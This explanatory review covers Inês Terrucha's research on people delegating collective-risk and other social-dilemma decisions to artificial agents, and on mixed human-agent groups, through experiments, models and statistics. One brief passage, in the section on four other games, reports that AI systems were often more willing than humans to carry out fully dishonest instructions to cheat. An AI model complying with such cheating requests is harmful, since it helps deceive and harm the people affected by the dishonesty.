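# Inês Terrucha's research on groups of humans and AI agents, and its relevance to AI governance

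## What does Inês Terrucha study, and how?

Inês Terrucha is a researcher at the University of Duisburg-Essen who studies how people behave when artificial agents make decisions for or alongside them. Most of her work concerns social dilemmas, where each individual's interest conflicts with the group's. Climate policy is the usual example, since every country gains if emissions fall but would rather others bore the cost. Terrucha combines experiments, in which people play simplified versions of these dilemmas, with mathematical models of how behaviour spreads through a population.

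She took a joint doctorate at Ghent University and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), supervised by Pieter Simoens in Ghent and Tom Lenaerts in Brussels. VUB (2024) announced the public defence for 26 August 2024. Her thesis is *Delegation of Conflict-of-Interest Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (2024), and the conflict is between a person's own gain and the group's. (The defence notice also prints a title about disease-causing gene variants, which belongs to another person's thesis.) In the abstract, Terrucha reports that people who delegate behave more prosocially but that their groups do not necessarily avoid disaster more often, and she favours "the controlled deployment of such agents". She has written little else that bears so directly on policy.

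The main results are in four papers that Terrucha and Elias Fernández Domingos wrote with colleagues. Fernández Domingos led the first and Terrucha the other three. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports laboratory experiments, mostly with students, that first appeared in a preprint, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021). The next two papers use models. *The art of compensation* (2024) examines how people might adapt to artificial partners. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better* (2024) examines what happens when people pick or program an agent that does not do what they intended. It treats this as a case of value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its users want. *Humans program artificial delegates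 to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025) reports experiments with 460 people playing online. None of the artificial agents in these papers is a language model. They follow simple fixed rules or, in one of the models, cooperate with a fixed probability.

At Duisburg-Essen, Terrucha works in Nils Köbis's group on how people understand algorithms and machines. Her profile page, RC Trust's *Dr. Inês Terrucha*, describes two current tracks. One continues the delegation experiments. According to RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), the study that she and Köbis presented in 2026 covers four other social dilemmas, includes language models among the agents and has a planned sample of 3,200 participants. The other track uses experience sampling, which collects people's reports during daily life, to record what they use AI for and how it affects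 their mood. A three-month fellowship in Amsterdam is part of this track. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Inês Terrucha*, she describes her project there as a study of whether asking a chatbot for advice works like a "weak tie", the kind of brief encounter with an acquaintance or stranger that is known to add to people's sense of belonging.

On her profile page, Terrucha sums up what she has learned so far as "AI can strengthen human cooperation and agency". This is defensible as a claim about what AI can do, though her results differ a good deal between games.

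The delegation research covers two situations. In one, a person, called the principal, acts through an artificial delegate, a software agent that makes the person's choices by rules fixed beforehand. Fernández Domingos and colleagues give the example of an apartment building with solar panels and a common battery, where each tenant's software has to meet that tenant's needs without draining the battery for everyone. In the other situation, people decide for themselves in a hybrid group, where some members are artificial agents. Drivers who share the road with self-driving cars are already in something like a hybrid group. A finding about one situation may not hold in the other, because a principal makes one decision in advance and then watches, while a member of a hybrid group keeps reacting to what the others do.

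### The collective-risk dilemma

All four papers use the same game, the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must contribute a set amount or its members risk losing everything they have kept. Milinski and colleagues introduced it in 2008 to model dangerous climate change in the laboratory. The details of the game vary between the papers.

Six players receive 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared public account. Players can see what the others gave in the previous round. If the account holds at least 120 units after the tenth round, all the players keep whatever they have not contributed. If it holds less, there is a 90% chance that all six lose everything they have left. Players don't get their contributions back in either case.

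A player who has contributed *x* units in total has 40 − *x* left at the end. The player keeps all of it if the group reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the player's expected payoff is (1 − *p*)(40 − *x*), where *p* is the risk of loss. The table shows these payoffs for several outcomes at three levels of risk.

| Outcome for the group | Player's own contribution | Expected to keep at 90% risk | At 50% risk | At 10% risk |
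|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six give 20; threshold met | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nobody gives anything | 0 | 4 | 20 | 36 |
| One gives nothing, five give 24; threshold met | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One gives nothing, five give 24; threshold met | 24 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Group stops at 118 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 18 |

At 90% risk, a group whose members each give a fair share of 20 does five times as well as a group that gives nothing. If five players will give 20 each whatever the sixth does, the sixth keeps 20 by doing the same but expects to keep only 4 by giving nothing, because the pot then falls short at 100. A player gains by free-riding only if the others make up the difference. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on compensation, which means contributing more when others contribute less, and less when they contribute more. Each player has a reason to wait and see whether the others will cover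 the shortfall. If too many do so, the group can fail after contributing most of what it needed. With 118 units in the pot, a player who gave 20 expects to keep 2, compared with 4 if nobody had given anything.

Lowering the risk changes the players' problem. Terrucha and colleagues set the risk at 50% in their 2025 experiment, with groups of four and a threshold of 80, so that the fair share was still 20. At that level, a group that gives nothing keeps 20 per head on average, the same as fair contributors, though a cautious player would still take a certain 20 over an even chance of 40 or nothing. At 90% risk, the researchers point out, the problem reduces to coordinating efforts. At 50%, a group that misses the threshold may have failed to coordinate, or its members may have preferred the gamble, and the experimenters wanted to find out which. At 10%, the group as a whole does better by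 contributing nothing, so little of the dilemma remains.

Groups of people often miss the threshold even when the expected payoff favours contributing. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original experiment, in which players started with 40 euros and the money from successful groups paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. Milinski and colleagues found that five of ten groups reached the threshold at 90% risk. Eight of twelve did so in the human-only groups that Fernández Domingos and colleagues used for comparison. In samples this small, the difference between a half and two thirds is only a couple of groups, so the human baseline for any claim that artificial agents raise the success rate is rather uncertain.

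In their paper on mistaken delegates, Terrucha and colleagues explain why the game suits research on delegation. Players make the same small decision repeatedly, a task people might want to hand over. The outcome appears only at the end, so interrupting the agent halfway would make little sense. The game is therefore a reasonable model of decisions made with no human in the loop, but a poorer model of an agent that asks for permission or that its owner can stop at any moment.

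### Modelling imitation

Two of the four papers contain no new human data. They rely on evolutionary game theory, which models a population whose members copy the strategies that earn more rather than working out the best move. *The art of compensation* models 100 adaptive individuals and a one-round version of the game, in which each player starts with 1 unit, cooperating costs 0.1, and a group of six needs three cooperators. The model first averages what cooperators and defectors earn over all the groups they might land in. Then one individual meets another who plays the other strategy, and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*β*Δ)), where Δ is how much more the other strategy earns and *β*, set to 2, determines how strongly earnings affect the choice. If both strategies earn the same, the individual is equally likely to switch or stay. If defectors earn 0.1 more, a cooperator who meets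 a defector switches 55% of the time, and a defector who meets a cooperator switches 45% of the time. This small difference adds up over many encounters. At one step in a hundred, the individual switches without comparing earnings, so neither strategy disappears for good. The model then gives the share of time the population spends at each level of cooperation in the long run.

When the game has several rounds, a player's strategy can depend on what the others have done. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated populations in which players could contribute early as a signal, pay a steady fair share, or wait and fill the gap. The model of mistaken delegates has five strategies. Three contribute a fixed amount every round, which is 0 for one, 2 for another and 4 for the third. A reciprocal player gives more when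 the others have given more, and a compensatory player does the reverse.

A model like this can show which habits would spread if people copied successful people and faced the assumed payoffs, but not whether people do this or would treat a machine partner as the model's individuals do. Terrucha and colleagues call the adaptive individuals "a proxy for potential human responses", describe the hybrid-group model as a thought experiment, and say that further experiments must test its conclusions.

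One result from the model of mistaken delegates conflicts with the 2022 experiment. In the model, more of the population ends up delegating when people choose ready-made agents than when they program their own. Participants in the experiment who had customised an agent, however, were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one from a menu. Terrucha and colleagues note the contradiction. The two measurements differ somewhat, since the model tracks which strategies survive long imitation and the questionnaire asked about playing once more. Still, the conflict is a reason not to treat the model as a forecast of what users will want.

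Small assumptions can also determine what a model predicts. An earlier model suggested that early contributions were unlikely, but in the 2025 experiment many people who played for themselves gave generously in the first rounds and less later. Terrucha and colleagues traced the difference to the model's assumption that the game stops once the group reaches its target. Without that assumption, the model also produced early contributors.

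### Two expectations about machines and cooperation

Earlier research supported opposite predictions, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues set out as competing hypotheses. One is that people become more selfish when they deal with machines or act through them. March's 2019 survey of more than 90 experiments with computer players found that people tend to act more in their own interest when such players are present, and often exploit them. Cohn and colleagues (2018) found that people cheated about three times as much when they interacted with a machine as with another person. Both results concern people who face a machine, while the evidence on people who act through someone else comes largely from human intermediaries. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let participants choose an agent to divide money on their behalf. Participants tended to choose the agents who gave the least away,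 and the agents took the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) found that the threat of punishment largely removed this effect, because agents who could be punished chose more fairly.

Newer experiments with AI lend this prediction some support. Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, reports that knowing other group members might consult AI made people contribute less to a public good, even though they could not use it themselves. In the games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated at least a fifth of the decisions in every situation to a language model. Delegating gave them a way to avoid blame for a selfish choice, but it also spared them from writing a justification, so some may have delegated just to save effort.

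The other prediction is that machines help people keep to cooperative plans. Someone who plays in person may start out generous, see others give little, and stop for fear of being taken advantage of. A delegate whose rules cannot change during the game prevents this by acting as a commitment device, which binds a person to a course of action in advance. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found that people who programmed a machine to act for them in a social dilemma cooperated more than people who acted directly, and attributed this to their thinking further ahead. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2020) found that delegation to other people could raise contributions in games with a threshold, where members mainly need to coordinate. From these findings, Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the effect of delegation depends on the situation, and that threshold games may suit it particularly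 well. The evidence for hybrid groups is less encouraging. Oliveira and colleagues (2021) reviewed 23 studies that used robots or virtual agents to prompt prosocial behaviour, and only about half reported a clear positive effect.

The predicted increase in cooperation may not require a machine. In 2017 de Melo, Marsella and Gratch found the same gain in fairness when participants stated beforehand what they would do in every possible situation, with no mention of programming an agent. If that holds generally, the benefit comes from deciding in advance, and a paper form might work as well as software.

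## Do people contribute more when an artificial agent acts for them?

In the collective-risk dilemma, people who act through an artificial delegate generally contribute more often than people who play for themselves, but it is much less clear that their groups avoid disaster more often. Delegating groups did better in the 2022 experiment, but in 2025 they did no better in one condition and much worse in another.

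### Choosing or building a delegate

The 2022 experiment used the six-player game with a threshold of 120 units and a 90% risk of loss. In one treatment, 90 participants each picked one of five ready-made agents. Three of these gave 0, 2 and 4 units respectively in every round. A compensator gave only if the other five players had together given 10 units or less in the previous round, and a reciprocal agent gave only if they had given 10 or more. Five players contribute 10 units when each gives the fair share of 2. The experimenters labelled the agents with letters, so nobody could pick one because its name sounded generous.

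In another treatment, 48 participants customised an agent by setting five numbers: its first contribution, a trigger level for the other players' total contribution, and what to give when that total was above, equal to or below the trigger. This allowed more than 800 different agents. If groups also did well in this treatment, the short menu could not explain the success of groups that chose from it. In both treatments, participants made a single decision and then watched ten rounds of play.

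Thirteen of the 15 groups with ready-made agents (87%) and seven of the eight with customised agents (87.5%) reached the threshold, compared with eight of the 12 human-only groups (66.7%). Fernández Domingos and colleagues report no significance test for this difference in their main text. Fisher's exact test on the published counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.36 for ready-made agents against human-only groups, meaning that if delegation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Pooling the two delegation treatments lowers the *p*-value only to about 0.20.

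There are two other reasons to treat the 2022 success rates as only a promising hint. The pandemic stopped the researchers from running more sessions with customised agents. The human-only groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to delegate or to play themselves.

Of the agents on offer, participants most often chose those that always gave 2 and those that compensated. They also chose generous and reciprocal agents more often, and agents that gave nothing less often, than a model based on the human-only groups had predicted. The preprint, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, reports that most participants said they wanted to maximise the group's chance of success rather than their own benefit. At 90% risk, however, these aims largely coincide, because a member of a failed group keeps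 on average only a tenth of what they have left.

Among the people who customised an agent, 31% made one that always gave 2, about 41% made one that compensated, and 8% made one that gave nothing. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe compensation as mostly selfish, since compensators are happy to let others contribute. The word "prosocial" in their title is therefore better read as wanting the group to reach the threshold than as being generous. Payoffs also varied more among delegators than among people who played for themselves.

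In both treatments, most delegators said they would rather play for themselves next time. Zhu et al. (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, describe a similar reluctance in a bargaining experiment with AI assistants. Groups gained most when the AI acted for people rather than advising or coaching them, but distrust of algorithms and a wish to make their own decisions discouraged many participants from delegating.

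### Accurate but imprecise

The 2025 experiment was larger, with 460 people in 115 groups of four. It used a threshold of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. Each player started with 40 "ECoins", worth 10 pence each. Some groups played for themselves and others programmed delegates. In each case, some groups could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round, while others could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4.

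The experimenters announced a second game with the same group only after the first had ended, so that nobody would use the first game to influence the second. Before the second game, delegators saw everyone's results and how the others had programmed their agents, and they could reprogram their own.

Programming meant filling in a table with four parts. This example is for the version with three choices:

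| Part of the table | What the principal decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting action | What to give in the first round | 2 |
| Strategy 1 | What to give if the others gave 0, 2 or 4 on average in the previous round | 4, 2 or 2 |
| Switch point | How much the public account must hold before the agent changes strategy (0 to 120) | 80 |
| Strategy 2 | The same decisions as in Strategy 1, for use after the switch | 0, 0 or 0 |

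The agent in the example starts with a fair share, gives double if the others give nothing, and stops once the group is safe. With five choices, the table has 12 settings instead of eight. Even then, an agent's responses are fairly coarse. It rounds the others' average to the nearest permitted contribution, and it responds to the size of the account only once, at the switch point. It also has no setting for the round number, so a principal cannot tell it to make up any shortfall at the end.

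Delegators contributed something in more rounds than other players did, and this pattern was consistent across both games and both sets of choices. Terrucha and colleagues tested this across all 460 individuals, but people in the same group react to one another, so the test probably overstates the certainty somewhat.

Delegating groups put more into the account in both games when there were three choices (one-sided *p* = 0.006 and 0.024), but there was no significant difference in either game when there were five. A one-sided test checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would double the second *p*-value to 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05.

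In the first game, 42 of 71 delegating groups reached the threshold (59%), compared with 37 of the 44 other groups (84%). Nearly all of this gap came from the groups with five choices. In both the first and second games, 91% of the five-choice groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with around half of those that delegated. With three choices, the success rates hardly differed. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that having five choices helps human players because a reluctant member can give 1 instead of 0, which provokes the others less.

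The researchers explain the delegators' failures by distinguishing accuracy from precision. A set of groups is accurate if its average contribution is close to the threshold, and precise if the groups' contributions cluster tightly around it. With three choices, delegating groups averaged 91.78 in the first game and 79.85 in the second, so they became very accurate, but they remained imprecise because some groups contributed well above 80 and others well below.

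An average close to the threshold is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. A group that gives 82 wastes 2 ECoins, while a group that gives 78 has a 50% chance of losing its remaining 82, an expected loss of 41. If people cannot control exactly how much their agents will give, they should aim above the threshold. The average overshoot in the first game cost each player about 3 ECoins, or 30 pence, which was arguably reasonable insurance.

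People who played for themselves could watch the account and adjust what they gave. They often gave generously early on, which few agents did. Most agents gave a roughly steady amount, whether high, fair or low, although only 16 of the 284 people who delegated had programmed an agent to give the same amount whatever happened. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that the agents may have settled into a stable pattern in which some kept making up for others' low contributions. This would also explain why members of delegating groups ended up with more unequal sums.

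The most encouraging result is that delegators whose group had missed the threshold in the first game raised their contributions in the second. Delegators whose group had succeeded lowered theirs. Among groups that played for themselves, those that had failed in the first game contributed less in the second than those that had succeeded, and they were less likely to reach the threshold. Terrucha and colleagues think delegators may have seen low contributions as mistakes rather than betrayal.

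That may be right, but only seven groups that played for themselves failed the first game, which is a small sample for comparison. Delegators had also seen one another's programs, so they could often tell that a low contributor had not set out to free-ride. People in the other groups could see only what members did, not what they had planned. Some of the resilience that the researchers attribute to delegation might come from this greater openness about intentions.

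VUB's press summary simplifies these results. It reports that people who delegate contribute more to the collective good, but omits that total contributions rose only with three choices. It also reports that delegation does not automatically lead to better outcomes, which understates the drop of some 40 percentage points in the success rate in one condition. A recent review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), goes further and describes the beneficial role of delegating to constrained agents as "demonstrated also in depth" by behavioural experiments, which is too strong a claim for the collective-risk dilemma.

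### Why the two experiments disagree

Terrucha and colleagues offer several reasons why delegation seemed to help in 2022 but not in 2025. Larger groups find it harder to coordinate, so agents may help them more, since an agent responds to the group's total rather than to each member. People who play for themselves are more likely to contribute nothing when they have only three choices. A 90% risk may also make people react more emotionally when others are selfish.

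The number of choices cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2025 delegating groups did no better than others even with the same three choices as in 2022. Risk and group size are harder to assess because neither experiment varied them. The 2022 participants were also mostly students in a laboratory, and they set up simpler agents. Those agents stopped giving once the account reached the threshold, whereas in 2025 a principal could use the switch point to make an agent do this.

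The 2022 difference could easily be due to chance, so there may not be much of a disagreement to explain. The 91% success rate of people who played for themselves with five choices is more puzzling. At 50% risk, they would have earned as much on average by giving nothing, and most groups in Milinski and colleagues' original experiment failed when the risk was below 90%. Terrucha and colleagues point out that the original experiment presented the game as a climate problem, which may have affected how people played.

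### Commitment or forethought?

Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute the benefit of delegation largely to commitment. Most of their human players gave 2 units in the first round, but fewer did so as the game went on and they saw what others were doing. A delegate cannot abandon its plan. But programming a delegate also makes people think ahead, which could change their behaviour even if they weren't bound to the plan.

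*Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports experiments that help to separate these explanations. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses, and the impunity game, in which only the player who refuses loses their share. People made fairer offers when they acted through an agent. As in the 2017 study, deciding in advance made offers fairer even without an agent.

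Commitment explains these results poorly. A proposer makes one offer before the other player acts, so there is no later temptation for an agent to prevent. De Melo and colleagues argue instead that people who consider many situations together look for a consistent rule, and that a norm such as fairness provides one.

The same researchers' 2019 experiments also count against a strict version of the commitment explanation, in which programming an agent increases cooperation only if people can't change their minds. In the experiments, 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma involving autonomous vehicles, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that programming the vehicles increased cooperation even when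 people could reprogram them during the interaction.

De Melo and colleagues cite work by Brandts and Charness, who found no difference between planning ahead and responding directly in the prisoner's dilemma or the game of chicken. The evidence that planning makes people fairer comes mainly from games about dividing money, and it may not apply to every kind of cooperation.

Terrucha and colleagues based their agent's table on a simplified version of the "strategy method", in which economists ask people to specify their choices in advance. They acknowledge that institutions, policies or contracts could have a similar effect, although an agent expresses only its own user's preferences. Their experiments lack a group of people who fill in the same table without being told that it programs an agent. That comparison would show whether the artificial agent adds anything. For now, forethought explains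 at least as much of the evidence as commitment does. The 2025 results also show a drawback of commitment, because the fixed rules that keep an agent to its plan prevent its user from topping up an account that is 2 ECoins short.

### Four other games

Terrucha's newer work with Nils Köbis tests whether the effect of delegation extends beyond the collective-risk dilemma. Köbis's earlier research gives reason to doubt that it does. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts the prosocial results of 2022 with his finding that delegation to AI may encourage dishonesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, explains that people asked machines to cheat for them, and that the machines were often more likely than humans to follow fully dishonest instructions.

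In the new study, participants decide for themselves, have to delegate, or choose whether to delegate. They control their agents in different ways. Depending on the type of agent, they write its rules, set its goals, select the data it learns from, or write a prompt for a language model. RC Trust (2026) reports the first results, which differ between the games:

| Game | What the players face | Effect of delegation |
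|---|---|---|
| Dictator Game | One person divides money with another, who has no say | More prosocial choices |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate | Less cooperation |
| Stag Hunt | Both players earn most if they cooperate together, but a player who cooperates alone earns least | Less cooperation |
| Snowdrift Game | Each player would rather the other did the work, but both do worst if neither does it | Less cooperation |

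RC Trust reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is impossible to tell how much delegation matters in any of the games. If the directions hold up, they narrow the case for delegation considerably. The Dictator Game result fits de Melo and colleagues' finding that people divide money more fairly when they plan ahead. Protection from betrayal cannot explain it, because the other person never acts.

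The Stag Hunt result is harder to reconcile with the earlier research. Fernández Domingos and colleagues had suggested that delegation might work especially well where people mainly need to coordinate, and the Stag Hunt is a standard example. Participants may have expected less cooperation from the other side when agents were involved, but that alone cannot explain why cooperation fell in both games. Such an expectation would make defecting sensible in the Stag Hunt, while in the Snowdrift Game a player who expects the other to do nothing earns more by cooperating.

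Across all four games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegation had earned them more than playing for themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. The 2022 delegators who said they would rather play had never played the game themselves, so they could not make this comparison. People who can make it seem to care about which option earns more, which may not favor cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects earns more than one that cooperates against the same partner, so people who choose by earnings could end up keeping the less cooperative agents.

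## What happens when humans and artificial agents share a group?

Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that groups mixing people and artificial agents did about as well as groups of people alone. Terrucha's main explanation is compensation, meaning that if some members contribute reliably, the rest have less reason to. Her model shows how this could happen, though some of its results depend on one of its assumptions about the agents. Most of the experiments with people test a different idea, that people treat machines worse than they treat one another.

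### The nudge treatment

In the "nudge" treatment of the 2022 study, three people played alongside three artificial agents, under the same rules as the other groups. The researchers took the agents from groups that had succeeded with customised delegates, hoping these agents would encourage people to cooperate. Participants knew that other people had designed the agents, but they were not told which members of their group were agents, and most could not tell.

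Eleven of the 16 mixed groups (68.8%) reached the threshold, compared with 66.7% of the human-only groups. The researchers concluded that their hypothesis was wrong, though with so few groups they could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The agents' success alongside one another does not make them good partners for people. Many customised agents were compensators, which contribute less when others are generous.

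People did behave somewhat differently in the hybrid groups. People in successful hybrid groups gave the maximum of 4 units more often after the second round than people in successful human-only groups, but they also more often gave nothing.

After the game, the researchers asked the 48 participants whether humans or agents had contributed more. In the five failed groups, 12 of the 15 people (80%) said humans, although the agents had contributed 0.33% more. In the 11 successful groups, 16 of the 33 people (48%) said humans, although the agents had contributed 8.48% more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues see this as a bias towards blaming the agents for failure.

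The answers from the failed groups are suggestive, since humans and agents had contributed almost the same amount and guessing would have split the answers about evenly. But they come from only 15 people, who saw five games between them. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.06 for the difference between failed and successful groups, and even that figure assumes that members of the same group answered independently. The paper's broader claim that most participants believe agents contribute less rests on 28 of 48 people.

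### How the compensation model works

Terrucha and colleagues built their 2024 model to examine how people might adapt if they met artificial partners again and again. The model puts its adaptive individuals, the stand-ins for people, in groups with artificial agents that never change. It uses these quantities:

- *N* is the number of members in a group, and *a* is how many of them are artificial agents.
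- *M* is the threshold, here the number of members who must contribute.
- *r* is the risk that everyone loses everything if fewer than *M* members contribute.
- *p* is the probability that the agents contribute (not the risk, as in the earlier payoff formula).

Each member starts with an endowment *b*, and contributing costs a fraction *c* of it. If *j* members contribute, a member who gives nothing has an expected payoff of *b*(1 − *r* + *rθ*), where *θ* is 1 if *j* is at least *M* and 0 otherwise. A contributor's expected payoff is lower by *cb*.

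Suppose that a group of six needs three contributors and consists of three humans and three agents. The endowment is 1, contributing costs 0.1, and the risk is 90%. One human's expected payoffs are then as follows:

| What the agents do | What the other two humans do | Payoff from giving nothing | Payoff from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three contribute | Anything | 1 | 0.9 |
| None contributes | Both contribute | 0.1 | 0.9 |
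| None contributes | At most one contributes | 0.1 | 0 |

If the agents contribute, a human who also contributes only loses 0.1. If they don't, a human whose contribution meets the threshold raises their own expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.9, but one who contributes when too few others do gets nothing in return. If each of the other humans contributes with probability *x*, contributing gives a higher expected payoff than not contributing when *x* is above one third.

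Agents that contribute only some of the time make this harder. A human's contribution changes the outcome only if the agents hold back and both other humans contribute. Contributing therefore raises a human's average payoff only if 0.9(1 − *p*)*x*² is greater than 0.1, where *p* is the chance that the agents contribute and *x* is the chance that each other human does. When the agents contribute 80% of the time, *x* must be above about 75%. When they contribute more than about 89% of the time, contributing never raises the human's average payoff, even if the other humans always contribute.

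Fairly reliable agents can therefore leave people worse off. If the agents contribute 80% of the time and the humans give nothing, each human's expected payoff is 0.82, compared with 0.9 if all three always contributed.

Terrucha and colleagues use groups of six with a threshold of three, and vary the number of agents from two to four. At high risk with two agents, the humans make up for uncooperative agents and groups almost always succeed. With three agents, groups do well if the agents contribute rarely or nearly always, and worse if they contribute at rates in between. Human cooperation at high risk falls sharply as the agents become more cooperative.

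When the risk is low, humans contribute little with or without agents, because giving up 0.1 to avoid a small chance of loss is not worthwhile. Adding cooperative agents therefore replaces few human contributions, and more groups succeed.

Humans aren't always worse off when they cooperate less. If three agents contribute every time, people who give nothing keep their whole endowment. Terrucha and colleagues worry that relying on machines could erode people's capacity to cooperate, but the model measures only how often people contribute in this one game, so it cannot show whether they would be less able or willing to cooperate elsewhere.

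Compensation also depends on the threshold. Terrucha and colleagues' 2022 preprint includes a version in which five of the six members must contribute. In that version, adding many cooperative agents increased human cooperation at high risk, because the agents made the target attainable.

### Replacing people or adding agents

Whether agents improve a group's chances depends on the original group. Terrucha and colleagues call it substitution when agents replace some members of a group of six, and addition when agents join a smaller group. A group formed by substitution should be compared with six humans, and one formed by addition with the smaller group on its own.

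In the model, a group of two humans and four agents at 90% risk, where the agents contribute half the time, reaches the threshold of three contributors 50% of the time. Replacing four humans with agents to form this group looks like a serious mistake, because six humans would usually do better. But adding four agents to two humans to form the same group raises the success rate from zero to 50%, because two humans alone could never supply three contributors.

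At low risk, agents raise a group's success rate whether they are added to the group or replace people in it. At high risk, adding agents to a group that could already reach the threshold leaves its success rate unchanged at best. Replacing people with cooperative agents generally lowers the success rate. Replacing a few people with uncooperative agents can raise it slightly, probably because the remaining people find it easier to sustain cooperation in a smaller group.

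In the 2022 preprint, which lacks this comparison, Terrucha and colleagues conclude that hybrid groups may succeed in a wider range of settings than human-only groups. In the published paper, they are more cautious and find that success generally improves only at lower risk, unless the people could not have reached the threshold without help.

Terrucha and colleagues consider adding agents the more useful comparison in practice because, on ethical grounds, they think AI should enhance people's work rather than replace it. But in the model, the threshold stays at three however many agents join, which suits a task of fixed size. If new members also increased what the group needed to achieve, adding them would help less.

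### Agents that act as a block

A less obvious limitation is that the model calculates expected payoffs as if all the agents in a group acted alike. With probability *p* they all contribute, and with probability 1 − *p* none of them does. Agents running the same software might behave like this, but agents that decided separately would not. If three agents each contributed half the time, independently of one another, three-quarters of groups would contain one or two contributing agents, and the model leaves these groups out.

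The omission matters most for groups of two humans and four agents, in which Terrucha and colleagues find that the humans do not cooperate at all. The researchers suggest that more groups would have succeeded if the humans had contributed a little to complement the agents. Under the model's assumption, however, these humans cannot affect the outcome, because either all four agents contribute, which is more than enough, or none does, and two humans are too few.

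The result would change if the agents acted independently. If each of the four agents contributed with probability 0.5 at 90% risk, a human could expect to gain about 0.24 by contributing if the other human gave nothing, and about 0.13 if the other human contributed. Imitation would then favour contributors, so the lack of cooperation in these groups is weak evidence of how people would respond to mostly reliable machines.

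The agents also bear no costs in the model, and Terrucha and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that this may be unrealistic. If the agents had owners, the owners would pay 0.1 each time an agent contributed, and the humans' savings would partly be the owners' losses. The assumption that the agents never learn is easier to defend. The researchers argue that companies want to guarantee what a product does, and that letting it adapt freely while in use could be risky.

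### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

Terrucha and colleagues cite experiments with people as support for compensation, in particular those of Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*. These date from before chatbots came into wide use. Participants played once with either an anonymous human or an AI agent, and learned that the AI was being developed to reason like a person. The main results were:

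| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player, after the first had cooperated) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken (similar to the Snowdrift Game) | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% (not a significant difference) |

People did not expect the AI to be selfish. In the Trust game, 83% of second players expected an AI partner to cooperate, compared with 79% for a human partner. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating. The small drop in cooperation with AI in this game suggests that people wanted the money rather than the satisfaction of beating a machine. Karpus and colleagues also report that people felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI.

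This differs from compensation, because the model's adaptive individuals would free-ride just as readily on a reliably generous person. In the experiments, people treated a partner differently because it was a machine. The experiments also involved pairs, so a person who exploited the AI hurt nobody else. In a hybrid group, holding back also puts the other humans at risk, which might make people less willing to do it.

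People's tendency to exploit machines differs between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* that participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) found no effect of labelling a group member as an AI rather than a human. They grouped three people with a simple scripted bot, telling some groups it was a human and others it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to give to a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. The bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the previous round's average.

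Among the 236 participants in the final sample, average contributions differed by only 0.4 tokens between the two labels, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.75 to 2.95. The analysis does not account for people in the same group influencing one another, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider. Most participants who had an AI teammate thought it had helped the group and said they would not blame it for failure, unlike many people in the failed groups of 2022.

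Mutzner and colleagues showed players only the group's total, so nobody could see what the supposed AI had given. They think this and the group's human majority may explain why the label made no difference. They contrast their result with work by Makovi and colleagues (2025), who found lower cooperation when people believed all their partners were machines.

However, the experiment does not test compensation, because its game has no threshold. Each token a player gives returns 0.375 tokens to that player whatever the others do, so generous partners cannot make a player's contribution unnecessary, as they can in the collective-risk dilemma.

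In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube found a clearer effect in a game that people played only once. Participants gave 7.39 of their 20 tokens when other members might consult AI, compared with 9.53 when nobody could, a fall of about 22%. They also saw members who might use AI as more socially distant. Participants had no earlier rounds to learn from, so they had to rely on their expectations, whereas players in a repeated game can respond to what the group does. That might explain why the two results differ, though a person who takes advice from AI also differs from an artificial group member.

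### Language models as group members

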